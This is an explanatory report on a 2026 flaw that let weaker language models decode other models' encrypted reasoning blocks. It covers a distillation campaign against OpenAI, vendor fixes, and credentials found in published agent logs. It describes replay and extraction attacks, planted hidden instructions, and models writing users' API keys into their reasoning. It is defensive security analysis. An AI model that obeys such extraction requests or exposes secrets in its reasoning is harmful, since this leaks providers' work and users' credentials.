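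| 24–25 July | 4,000 users send OpenAI 16,000 prompts that fit the extraction pattern |
| 28 July | OpenAI stops the campaign |
| 10 August | Panfilov and colleagues publish their paper, by which time their attacks no longer work |
| 30 September | OpenAI discloses the campaign |

According to OpenAI's dates, outsiders were trying to exploit the flaw for about four weeks. The flaw was open for at least two months, because Green had moved blocks between accounts before the end of May. It was probably open longer, since nothing suggests that OpenAI's servers had only just started accepting replayed blocks when Green tried this.

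The end date is also approximate. OpenAI could have stopped the campaign on 28 July by banning accounts, before changing how its servers handled blocks. According to Johnson, outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August. If these were Panfilov and colleagues, who say that the companies' changes followed their disclosure, the technical fix probably came in the first days of August. In that case it's hard to say whether the campaign or the researchers' report prompted it. Replay still worked through Microsoft's Azure cloud in September, so the fix hadn't reached every place that sold OpenAI's models.

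Some of the earliest activity that OpenAI noticed might have come from the researchers, who were sending its servers the same kind of request in the same week. OpenAI said it wasn't clear that all the activity was related. The researchers' requests can't account for the peak, which involved thousands of users.

Green's post came out about a month before the earliest activity OpenAI observed, but this timing does not establish that the operators got the idea from it. They could have had the same idea independently, and they may have started before OpenAI first observed them.

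OpenAI disclosed the campaign nine weeks after stopping it. Panfilov and colleagues' August paper presented distillation by replay as something a competitor could do, but according to OpenAI, someone had already spent most of July attempting it.

### Who was behind it?

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity, but not the whole campaign, to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Johnson found that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution. When asked for more information, OpenAI declined "for security reasons".

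This may be a reasonable precaution, since explaining how an account was traced helps the next operator avoid detection, but it leaves outsiders with only OpenAI's word. Anthropic was a little more forthcoming in February, when it accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. It said data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If Anthropic was also right that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, then Moonshot had wanted this kind of material for months. That makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, though it isn't evidence about who sent the prompts in July.

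Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the CyberScoop article includes no reply. Moonshot also hadn't answered CyberScoop about earlier distillation accusations in July.

The Chinese government has been more willing to respond, though not to this particular accusation. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covers the first direct official reply to the claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling American models. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had done this, but argued that distillation is common in both countries. On 9 September, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the July campaign, it rejected further American accusations as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

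The dates mostly count against a link between the campaign and Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, more than a week before the campaign peaked, so reasoning taken at the peak can't have helped to train it. The low-level activity before 16 July came very late in K3's development, so any benefit to Moonshot would more likely have gone into a later model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that month that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The September announcement doesn't contradict this, because people working for Moonshot could have tried to extract OpenAI's reasoning in July whether or not K3 had learned from OpenAI's models.

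### Other ways to get the reasoning

Replay was only one way to obtain hidden reasoning, and perhaps not the most productive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers distillation campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. The extraction techniques it describes mostly use prompts that get Claude itself to reveal its reasoning. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude or Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the laboratory used those in a larger campaign.

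Alibaba ran the largest campaign that Anthropic has measured. Its software added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 write out reasoning in the visible answer. Alibaba then used the transcripts to help train its Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The prompts OpenAI counted over two days in July equal about half a percent of that daily peak.

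Claude writes reasoning obtained this way for the answer, so it may differ from the private reasoning that a replayed block contains. Alibaba evidently still found it worth collecting in enormous quantities. Context binding would not prevent this collection, because it doesn't involve replaying a block.

Anthropic says it has published only a small sample of the techniques it has seen, so its examples can't rule out that someone replayed Claude's blocks before August. Replay would also have been hard to detect because the decoding didn't involve the stronger model.

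The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory the same month. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists extracting chain-of-thought reasoning among the advanced tactics of China-based AI companies. According to the advisory, MiniMax distilled such reasoning, along with other skills, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. That was more than six months before the July campaign, and the agencies don't link MiniMax's work to encrypted blocks.

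The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, Moonshot probably didn't get Fable 5's hidden reasoning through a cheap model like Haiku, which couldn't read Fable 5's blocks. The data may have been ordinary answers. According to the advisory, Moonshot distilled skills such as software engineering and mathematics, which it could have done from answers alone.

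### Does Kimi K3 carry traces of Claude's reasoning?

Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of distillation in Kimi K3 itself. They gave K3 a short opening from the Opus 4.8 reasoning they had decoded, let it continue, and compared its visible answer with the one Opus had given.

One of their examples is a physics problem about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities. When K3 reasoned from scratch, it began its answer with a plain sentence and no heading. The researchers then started K3's reasoning with only the first line or so of Opus's, which identifies the type of system and notes that the photons can't share a cavity. K3 wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer itself. This time its answer opened with the same heading as Opus's, "Setting Up the Problem", followed by nearly the same sentences, with the same words in bold.

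The effect also appeared across a larger set of science and mathematics problems. The overlap between K3's answers and Opus's was 0.305 with the borrowed opening and 0.160 without it. A control model, Inkling, showed no significant change in the same test.

Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, but if that fully explained K3's shift, Inkling, the control, should have shifted too. K3 seems to have associated this way of starting to reason with Claude's way of answering, and training on Claude's output is an obvious way to learn that association.

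But Panfilov and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and present the decoded traces as a way to probe whether a model responds unusually strongly to another's reasoning. A strong response can't show how the model acquired it. The analysis also has only one control model, Inkling, which may simply be less inclined than K3 to follow the style of an opening. And because Claude's answers are common online, K3 could have picked up some of Claude's habits from ordinary web pages.

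Even if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude, the test can't distinguish stolen reasoning from other material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning openly, and the US agencies list it among the models that Moonshot distilled. Moonshot could have collected that model's reasoning and answers without decoding anything. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot also served Claude to users in place of Kimi and collected the exchanges for training. Either practice might produce a model that starts writing in Claude's style after a few words of its reasoning.

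## What did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google change by August 2026?

By 10 August 2026, when Panfilov and colleagues published their paper, the attack they had run in July no longer worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The changes each company made are harder to establish. The researchers describe the fixes in one sentence that names no company, while a security firm that tested OpenAI the same month describes a narrower fix.

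### From disclosure to publication

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw privately before publishing, but they give no dates for their reports or for the fixes.

| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers run the attack on models from all three companies | Early July |
| Researchers report it to the three companies, to Microsoft and to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets | No date given |
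| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledge the report | No date given |
| The companies' fixes take effect | No date given, but before publication |
| The paper appears | 10 August |
| The security firm Xint finds that the attack fails at OpenAI | August, no day given |
| Anthropic's cutoff date: accounts created from now on face a new check on reasoning blocks | 31 August |

The reports, replies and fixes all came in the roughly five weeks between the tests and the paper. OpenAI may have had less than ten days to respond, if the August report that Johnson mentions came from Panfilov and colleagues. But Johnson may instead mean a flaw that Xint found in OpenAI's API that month.

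The paper records only that the companies acknowledged receiving the report, not that they agreed with it. In their later post for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues write that all the companies "very quickly acknowledged and mitigated" the flaws. Either way, this was a much stronger response than Green got in May.

### What a failed attack can establish

Xint also tried the paper's attack on OpenAI's models in August and got no reasoning trace, according to Becker (2026) in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*. This makes it less likely that the researchers' attempts failed for a reason specific to them, such as OpenAI having flagged their accounts. For Anthropic and Google, the evidence is the researchers' own failed attempts.

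A company could have stopped the attack by making its servers reject replayed blocks. If it only trained the smaller model to refuse or filtered its answers, the server would still decrypt the block for the wrong request, and an attacker with a better prompt might extract the text.

Panfilov and colleagues ran compatibility tests in July that could have distinguished these cases, but for August they report only that the extraction attacks no longer reproduce.

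An attacker can plant a hidden instruction in someone's session without making the model reproduce any text, so a fix aimed at copying would not prevent that attack. The paper's statement about reproducibility covers the extraction results. The Snyk post makes the broader claim that "the attacks described here" no longer work, which would include planted instructions.

Both statements are about the routes the researchers had tried on the companies' own APIs. Replay still worked through Microsoft's Azure cloud in September, although the researchers had told Microsoft about it before publication. Xint found a different way to get OpenAI's reasoning in the same month it confirmed that the first no longer worked.

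### OpenAI

OpenAI announced a fix for decryption across conversations when it disclosed the July distillation campaign. Johnson gives no date for the fix and doesn't explain what the server now checks.

Becker says more specifically that OpenAI's August mitigations "only block replaying reasoning into a different model". The evidence that they block this differs from the evidence that they block nothing else. Xint tested directly whether the server checked the conversation by sending an encrypted reasoning block back to the model that had produced it, with part of the original conversation missing. The server still decrypted it. OpenAI confirmed the problem and closed that route on 23 October.

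The other part, that the server did check the model, seems to be an inference from the failure of the paper's attack. The inference is reasonable, but the attack would also have failed if OpenAI had made the decoder model, GPT-5.6 Luna, better at refusing.

Becker doesn't say how strict the model check was. Of the 21 OpenAI pairs that worked in July, 15 involved two different models. If OpenAI blocked all 15, a customer who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol mid-conversation would have lost the earlier reasoning. OpenAI could have avoided this by letting newer models read older blocks while stopping Luna from reading Sol's blocks.

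### Anthropic

Anthropic has published much more about its checks, but the checks it describes in detail came too late to explain what happened by 10 August. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* says the API now checks that a block comes back with the same standing instructions, tools and messages that preceded it. For most of the models concerned, this check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August. The earliest of these models, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

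The article also says the change builds on existing measures. It names "enhanced distillation classifiers" (programs that look for signs of distillation) and restrictions on moving reasoning from advanced models to weaker ones. The restriction on Fable 5 was already in place in July. Anthropic doesn't say when it enhanced the classifiers.

In the July tests, Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and the older models tested could all use each other's blocks. Anthropic's current reference page for developers, *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the help article, still lists them as able to do so. The documented rules therefore still allow Haiku 4.5 to read Opus 4.8's reasoning, which is the pairing the researchers used in their factoring example.

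The same page doesn't list these older models among those with a conversation check or an account check. According to Anthropic's guide to thinking, some Claude models may refuse a request for their reasoning, but the guide's list of those models starts with Fable 5 and Opus 5 and leaves out Haiku 4.5.

The attack on Haiku nevertheless failed, most likely because of the classifiers, which could catch the copying without changing which blocks the server accepts. Anthropic may also have added a check without documenting it, or added one in August and removed it later.

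From September, Anthropic made its restrictions much tighter on new models. Models older than Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.1's blocks, according to Anthropic's release notes for developers. On Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block works only in the account that created it or a linked one, such as another account in the same parent organization. Anthropic says this helps prevent a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it, and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban. Anthropic also now says a user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. In May, it had told Green it saw no security implications in replay.

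Anthropic started the conversation check with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. Users with older accounts can still edit conversations on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Johnson reports, citing security experts at Google and elsewhere, that Chinese companies buy accounts by the thousand on black and gray markets. Accounts opened before 31 August may now be worth more to these companies. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies the check to every account.

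In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that the company's new methods together cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic calls the evidence early. The figure covers distillation in general, so it doesn't show how well the August fix stopped replay.

### Google

The evidence that Google changed anything comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who say that Google acknowledged their report and that their attack on Gemini then stopped working. Becker tested OpenAI, not Google.

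In July, the attack worked between 30 pairs of different Google models, more than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Google may have since blocked those pairs, tied reasoning blocks to conversations, or made Gemini Robotics 1.6 refuse to copy reasoning. Any of these changes would explain why the attack failed.

Developers might not have noticed such a change, because Google's servers already determine which blocks are compatible after a model switch. If the servers started accepting fewer blocks, developers would not need to change their software.

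### Did the fixes tie blocks to the conversation?

In the Snyk post, Panfilov and colleagues write that the companies "largely" fixed the flaw by tightening how their servers validate blocks. As an example, they describe adding a hash of session-specific information, so that a block works only in its original conversation and with its original model. A hash is a short fingerprint of a longer text, and changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint. In the notation used earlier, the server could set the associated data to

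$$A = H(\text{model name}, \text{conversation before the block})$$

where $H$ computes the fingerprint. Decryption then fails if the model or the earlier conversation differs. A server that checked only the model, as Becker describes, would leave the conversation out of the calculation or compare the model's name separately.

Both versions would stop Haiku from reading the Opus block in the factoring example. If the attacker instead sent that block back to Opus in a new conversation, only the fuller check would reject it. Under the model check, the attacker would still have to get past Opus's training to refuse, an obstacle that using Haiku had avoided.

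| Attempt | Conversation and model check | Model check only |
|---|---|---|
| Send a strong model's block to a smaller sibling | Stopped | Stopped |
| Send a block to the same model in a different conversation | Stopped | Open |
| Move a planted instruction into another session that uses the same model | Stopped | Open |
| Resend a stranger's complete published conversation to the same model | Open | Open |
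| Ask the same model for its reasoning later in the original conversation | Open | Open |

"Open" means that the server would give the model the reasoning, though the model might still refuse to reveal it.

The fuller check makes planted instructions much harder to hide. In the paper's first demonstration, the attacker gave o4-mini the instruction in an ordinary message, then moved only the resulting block. If the block works only with the conversation that produced it, the attacker has to include the message too, and the victim can read it.

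A complete published conversation passes both checks because nothing in it has changed. An attacker would also need the standing instructions and tool list, which published logs may not include. Tying blocks to accounts would stop a stranger from doing this, but customers could still ask a model about their own conversations.

For OpenAI in August, Becker's version is more convincing. If the server had been checking the conversation, Xint's block should have failed, but it didn't. The Snyk post gives its description only as an example and doesn't attribute it to OpenAI. The description closely resembles what the researchers recommend in their paper, so it may reflect their advice as much as their knowledge of any company's servers.

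OpenAI's statement, as Johnson paraphrases it, seems closer to Snyk's version because it concerns moving data between conversations. But it dates from the end of September and may describe what the attackers had done rather than what the server checked. If the operators were using a different model as their decoder, stopping Luna from reading Sol's blocks would have ended that kind of extraction.

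Snyk's description could still be accurate for Google, or for a check that Anthropic didn't document. The Snyk post mentions other researchers' responses to the paper, so it came out after 10 August and may describe some later changes. The closest published match is the set of rules Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1, but those rules are looser than the example because they let newer models read many older models' blocks.

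### What the checks cost developers

Panfilov and colleagues warned that strict binding could break compaction and model switching, because both change something the server would check. Anthropic's documentation shows how this works in practice, but only for the checks Anthropic introduced after August.

Suppose a developer's software writes the current time into Claude's standing instructions before every request. Those instructions come before every reasoning block in the conversation, so on a model with the new check, each update invalidates all existing blocks. By default, the API then rejects the request with an error. The same happens if the software shortens old messages, inserts reminders among them or changes the list of tools partway through the conversation.

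The developer can choose to have the API drop the invalid blocks instead. The request then succeeds, but Claude loses its earlier reasoning and may have to redo it. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens, which customers pay for, and recommends it only as a stopgap. It expects software that does its own compaction to be affected most often. Anthropic offers its own compaction service and a way to change tools mid-conversation, both still in beta. Users of Claude's website and Claude Code don't need to change anything, because Anthropic's software handles the blocks for them.

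Switching models causes less trouble, because the API drops unreadable blocks without an error or a charge. A customer who moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 loses the benefit of Fable's reasoning while Opus is answering, but regains it on returning to Fable if the software has kept the blocks. When a model refuses a request and another automatically takes over, the replacement can't read the first model's reasoning either, so it may have to repeat work the customer has already paid for.

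OpenAI's API now automatically drops the reasoning that follows an edited message, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei was summarizing a November post by OpenAI and doesn't say when this began. The change spares developers errors, but those who don't know about it may notice only that the model has become slower or more forgetful.

Anthropic's conversation check also makes cleaning up a conversation more disruptive. If a password turns up in an early message, Anthropic advises developers to delete it along with every reasoning block after that point, since any of those blocks might repeat it. Claude then continues without that reasoning.

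## Did smaller models stay vulnerable after the August patches?

In August, Panfilov and colleagues reported that their attack had stopped working at all three companies. No first-hand test known to be from that month shows a smaller model still decoding a stronger model's reasoning blocks after the patches.

Some evidence does support the claim. According to Becker, Xint found in August that two older OpenAI models would write out GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning if they received it in a compaction item instead of a reasoning block. In September, Haiku 4.5 could still decode Claude Sonnet 4.6's blocks through Microsoft's Azure cloud. But neither result was public in August, so the claim must have come from another source.

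### How readers could have misread the paper

Panfilov and colleagues mention the fixes in the disclosure section and in a statement after the acknowledgments, where many readers wouldn't look. The abstract omits the fixes, uses the present tense to describe the blocks as interchangeable, and ends with the researchers' proposed defenses. Anyone who read only the abstract could reasonably have concluded that the flaw was still unpatched.

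The discussion of defenses is even more confusing, because it describes how traces "remain highly portable" under "the current implementation". "Current" probably means July, because the researchers tested the APIs early that month and their reference list shows they last consulted the companies' documentation on 26 July. But the sentence may also have been true in August, when, according to Becker, OpenAI's server still accepted blocks without their full original conversation.

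The closest thing to the claim about smaller models is a warning in the paper's conclusion. Panfilov and colleagues write that a provider is only as secure as its weakest link, and that attackers can use flaws in its "least capable or legacy models" to get around the safeguards on its best ones. This is advice to providers, based on evidence from July, and it includes no tests made after the August patches. A hurried summary may have combined the warning with news of the patches and concluded that small models were still vulnerable, though this is a guess.

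### What others wrote in August

Several August accounts treated the flaw as fixed. The security news site The Hacker News described the replay in the past tense, as something that happened during testing, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google API Flaw Let Weaker AI Models Decode Stronger Models' Reasoning* (2026). Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, wrote that the affected companies had since added mitigations. The AI researcher Raffel called the vulnerability "now patched" in *Updates, August 2026* (2026). These accounts seem to rely on the paper, so they add little independent evidence that the fixes worked.

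By contrast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was "still shocked the frontier labs haven't patched this stuff", according to LobsterBlog's *The Encryption Was the Convention* (2026), from a newsletter that an AI agent writes. Lambert, who was in China when the paper came out, also said people there had hinted that every laboratory did this. He was arguing that governments needn't act on distillation if the companies make their products work as intended.

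As quoted, Lambert doesn't mention smaller models or describe a test. LobsterBlog published the remark on 12 August, two days after the paper, and doesn't say where Lambert made it. Lambert may have missed the note about mitigations, or may have used "this stuff" to mean distillation more broadly, since Alibaba had collected Claude's reasoning on a huge scale without replaying any blocks. The remark shows that a well-informed person thought the problem was still open, but it gives no evidence that the problem was still open.

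On 17 August, *Encrypted LLM Reasoning Traces Can Be Recovered* (2026), from Security Arsenal, which sells security services, called the technique "published and reproducible today" and said there was no patch. As support, it cited Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had published a hands-on account on the blog Embrace The Red a few days earlier. No other August account that describes the flaw as open refers to a new test.

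Security Arsenal is unreliable on that test because it misdescribes the attack. In the paper's attack, the provider's server decrypts the block, whereas Security Arsenal describes attackers who capture a company's traffic and defeat the encryption offline by analyzing patterns in the data.

This mistake could explain why Security Arsenal thought there was no patch. If the encryption itself were broken, a provider could do nothing about blocks that someone had already captured. But if attackers need the provider's server to decrypt a block, the provider can make the server refuse. Security Arsenal also noted that the flaw had no CVE number, the standard label for a publicly catalogued vulnerability, but a provider can fix a flaw on its own servers without requesting one. The article's detection rules are dated 15 June, eight weeks before the paper they are supposed to address.

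The meaning of Rehberger's result depends on when the tests were run and which models were involved, but Security Arsenal gives neither detail. It says Rehberger was building on the paper, which suggests the tests took place after 10 August, when the fixes were already in place. Rehberger could also have started earlier from Green's post in May and published only after the paper came out.

If Rehberger did recover reasoning after the fixes, that could still be consistent with the failed attempts. OpenAI's server still accepted blocks returned to the model that wrote them, so a researcher with a good enough prompt might have got Sol to reveal its own reasoning. The attack would also have worked through a cloud service that hadn't received the fix. But a transfer from Sol to Luna on OpenAI's own API after 10 August would contradict the other evidence, because both Panfilov and colleagues and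 Xint report that the attack had stopped working there.

The table puts the tests and claims in order.

| Source | When the test took place | Result or claim |
|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues, main tests | Early July, before the fixes | Smaller models decoded stronger models' blocks |
| Panfilov and colleagues, later attempts | After the fixes, by 10 August | The attack failed |
| Xint, according to Becker | August, after the fixes | The same attack failed at OpenAI |
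| Rehberger, according to Security Arsenal | No date given | Rehberger recovered reasoning |
| Lambert, quoted by LobsterBlog | No test described | The companies hadn't patched the flaw |
| Javaheri and colleagues | September, through Azure | Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna decoded other models' blocks |

The September result is the clearest first-hand evidence that replay between models still worked after the August fixes. Whether it worked depended on where the customer bought access, because the same models had stopped working as decoders on the companies' own APIs. The result therefore doesn't show that the companies had patched their large models and neglected the small ones.

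### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

Calling a small model vulnerable may mean that it can read blocks from other models, that someone can get it to write out its own reasoning, or that it lacks the training that makes a stronger model refuse. In July, Haiku 4.5 had the first and third weaknesses.

A cross-model check, which compares the model that wrote a block with the one about to read it, removes only one of the weaknesses.

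| Meaning of "vulnerable" | Does a cross-model check close it? |
|---|---|
| The smaller model can read another model's blocks | Yes, for every pair of models that the check blocks |
| Someone can get the smaller model to write out its own reasoning | No, because the same model wrote the block and reads it |
| The smaller model lacks the stronger model's refusal training | No, though the weakness exposes less while other models' reasoning can't reach it |

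How well the check works depends on which pairs it blocks. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that servers could reject every block from a model version other than the one the customer is using. This rule would be simple and safe, but inconvenient for customers who upgrade mid-conversation.

Letting newer models read older models' blocks, but not the reverse, would spare those customers. But it would still allow what happened in July, when GPT-5.6 Luna decoded the reasoning of GPT-5, an older model. Security depends on whether the model reading a block is at least as good at refusing as the model that wrote it, and a new budget model may be worse at refusing than last year's flagship.

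The second weakness can't disappear entirely as long as models read their own earlier reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a model must receive the text in readable form to use it. Unless the model can resist every attempt to make it repeat that text, they write, the blocks are only "semi-hidden", however good the encryption is. This applies to large models as well as small ones.

How much the second weakness matters depends on what the provider or customer wants to protect. A competitor training a leading model would rather have Sol's reasoning than Luna's, so a provider might accept some leakage from its cheapest model. Customers have more reason to worry about that leakage, because a password pasted into a conversation with a small model may end up in its reasoning, and a thief could use it just as easily as one from a large model's reasoning.

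The third weakness does no harm on its own, but it makes any new route to the model more dangerous. In Xint's August discovery, for example, the older models copied out Sol's reasoning once it reached them in another form.

Anthropic's position is harder to judge. Going by its developer documentation, Haiku 4.5 still has the first and third weaknesses. This is the best argument that a smaller model stayed vulnerable, but the attack on Haiku had stopped working by 10 August. If Anthropic's classifiers stopped it, Haiku's safety depends on how well they recognize attempts to copy reasoning. In that case, a cleverly disguised request might still succeed, though nobody has reported one that did.

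Any of the three weaknesses could remain in Google's smaller models, because the failed attack on Gemini doesn't show what Google changed.

### Training small and old models to refuse

Panfilov and colleagues recommend context binding and training models to recognize and reject requests to write out hidden reasoning. They argue that replay needs a cooperative decoder, so a stolen or replayed block is of little use if every model that can read it refuses to copy it. The two measures complement each other because refusal training limits what a model will do with any reasoning that reaches it despite binding.

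A provider that trains only its best models this way gets little benefit, because attackers can choose which model to ask. A model's capabilities are a poor guide to how much protection it needs against copying a trace, because copying takes so little ability. Lighter safeguards for the least capable models are reasonable for many other dangers, because a model that can't design a weapon needs less protection against requests to design one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes safeguards "adapted to each model's capability profile" for Sol, Terra and Luna in a passage about biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks.

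Luna had some protection, which made it the hardest of the three decoders to use. The claim that smaller models lack refusal training is therefore too broad even for July, when the attack worked on all of them.

Refusal training also has to be very good, because an attacker can try again. If a model refuses a proportion $r$ of requests and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

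$$1 - r^n$$

Even if a model refuses 95% of attempts, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. At a refusal rate of 99.9%, that chance falls to about 5%.

The refusal rate changes the cost just as sharply. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost $720, which assumes that each one works the first time. With a 95% refusal rate, an attacker would need an average of 20 attempts per trace, and the bill would rise to at most $14,400. That is less than half of what the researchers spent on API credits for the whole project, and a competitor could easily afford it. With a 99.9% refusal rate, the bill could reach $720,000 and the job would take about 10 million requests, which would be much harder to hide. The true costs would be lower, because a refusal is much shorter than a copied trace.

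Real attempts aren't independent, however, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, as the researchers did with Haiku. A model might refuse 99.9% of the requests in a provider's test and still comply every time with one prompt that the test left out. The average refusal rate therefore matters less than whether anyone can find such a prompt. Panfilov and colleagues don't report how often Haiku 4.5 or Luna refused after the August fixes, so it isn't clear whether either model got better at refusing or something else stopped the attack.

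This training would probably make small models somewhat less useful. Customers buy them for routine work such as copying, reformatting and pulling facts out of documents, and a request to copy out hidden reasoning can look much like any other copying request. A model trained to refuse such requests may also refuse some legitimate ones. Providers would also have to retrain older models, which customers have built software around and expect to stay the same. A separate output filter avoids retraining, but attackers may find ways to disguise the text.

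Refusal training acts on a model's visible answer and doesn't require control over its reasoning, so it should carry less risk of making that reasoning harder to monitor.

Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of models that are no longer at the frontier, so that many more people could check it for signs of trouble. An old model would then not need to keep its own reasoning secret, so the second weakness would no longer matter for that model. But if it could still read blocks from newer models, it would have to show users its own reasoning while refusing to copy the newer models' reasoning. A cross-model check would remove the need to distinguish between the two.

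## What private data had leaked, and can old logs still be read?

Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, for example to let others check a benchmark result. These logs include the encrypted reasoning blocks unless someone removes them. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 published sessions from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and decoded 315,320 blocks by replaying them to smaller models. They found private data in 1,028 of the blocks (0.3%) and 328 of the sessions (4.9%). The share of sessions is higher because a session had 47 blocks on average and was counted if any of them contained private data.

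The August patches made these old logs harder to read, but probably not impossible.

### How the researchers counted

Claude Haiku 4.5 first listed anything in the decoded traces that looked sensitive, flagging 27,165 blocks. The researchers wanted this pass to miss as little as possible, so it also picked up placeholders and the names of settings. A second model check then kept only items that had the form of a real secret or personal detail. An API key, for example, had to contain a random-looking string.

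The researchers designed the second check to ignore any sign that a key had expired or was only for testing, so the results count strings that look like working keys. Some may have been useless by the time anyone decoded them. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them and don't report trying any, which would have meant breaking into strangers' accounts.

The number of leaking blocks could also be too low. According to the paper's appendix, the second check covered 6,950 of the flagged blocks, with no explanation of what happened to the other 20,215. The researchers may have already ruled them out another way, but if nobody checked them, some probably contained real secrets too.

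The sessions came from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but all 315,320 blocks counted in the appendix came from GPT (237,209) or Claude (78,111). The scan therefore did not measure how much private data Gemini's blocks contained.

### Real people and invented ones

The paper's abstract reports 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Both totals include items from benchmark sessions, in which an agent works on a test task, often with made-up data. For example, ClawBench tests agents on everyday online tasks and gives them an invented person called Alex Green, with a passport and a payment card. When an agent reasons about booking a flight for Alex Green, the scan counts the details as leaked personal information.

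The appendix also gives counts without the benchmark sessions. Adding up its categories produces this table.

| Kind of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Of those, found only in hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| These three together | 912 | 681 | 59 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
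| Everything | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The paper's two grand totals, 912 and 704, aren't directly comparable because only the 704 includes the "other" category. With "other" included in both, removing the benchmark sessions reduces the total from 941 to 704.

The 126 credentials from genuine sessions were 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. A program uses an API key or access token to identify itself to a service, so a thief who has one can often act as its owner or run up charges. The personal information was mostly names (130), along with 36 postal addresses and 30 email addresses. All nine payment cards in the scan came from benchmarks.

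People who run benchmarks sometimes have their own real keys in the session, so leaving out benchmark sessions may hide a few genuine leaks.

The total of 704 also overstates the problem, because 279 of the items are file or repository paths. A path can reveal a username or the name of a private project, but it's rarely a secret in the way a password is. In the second check, the model was told to reject file paths, but also to keep doubtful cases and any group of values that included a real one, which may be how so many paths got through. The 126 credentials and 204 pieces of personal information are a better measure of the harm.

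Some of the data belonged to people who had no part in the conversation. One decoded trace from Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists what appear to be a hair salon's customers, by name, with their treatments and what they paid.

### Were the recovered secrets accurate?

Comparing trace lengths couldn't rule out that a decoder model had got a key slightly wrong or made one up. The scan offers better evidence, because 640 of the 704 items also appeared elsewhere in the session's log. If the decoder saw only the encrypted block, as in the researchers' basic method, it could hardly have produced the same key or address without copying it correctly.

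The other 64 items lack that confirmation. Some could be copying errors, because a visible key with one wrong character would look like a new key that appeared only in the reasoning.

The researchers also examined 156 ClawBench runs involving an invented person whose details they already knew. The decoded reasoning from both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained the correct name and street address. Only the Opus reasoning contained a password or session token, though the two models may not have reasoned about the same details.

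### Why cleaning the visible text failed

To publish a log safely, developers usually search it for names and passwords and replace them. This doesn't work on the encrypted blocks, which they can't read or alter, so the only way to remove private data from a block is to delete the whole block.

Asking an agent to anonymize a session can make a leak worse. Panfilov and colleagues found that the model often reread the whole conversation and, in its hidden reasoning, listed the sensitive values to remove. In one example, GPT-5.2 Codex recalled the API keys that had to come out before a project went onto GitHub. The visible files could then be clean while the log of the cleanup held all the keys in one place.

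Private data can end up in a model's reasoning even when the model handles it carefully. When one user pasted an API key into a chat, Haiku 4.5 copied the key into its reasoning, along with a note not to repeat it in the answer.

The 64 items that appeared only in hidden reasoning included 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords. The researchers suggest that users had removed some of these from the visible text before publishing. Others may have come from the model's memory, meaning facts that a service stores about a user and supplies in later sessions, so the user might never have typed them in that session.

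The other 640 items were already in the visible log, so an attacker didn't need to decode anything to get them. The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, since all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the visible text. That is a good reason not to rely on cleaning, but in this sample the flaw itself exposed 16 extra credentials, while ordinary carelessness had already exposed 110.

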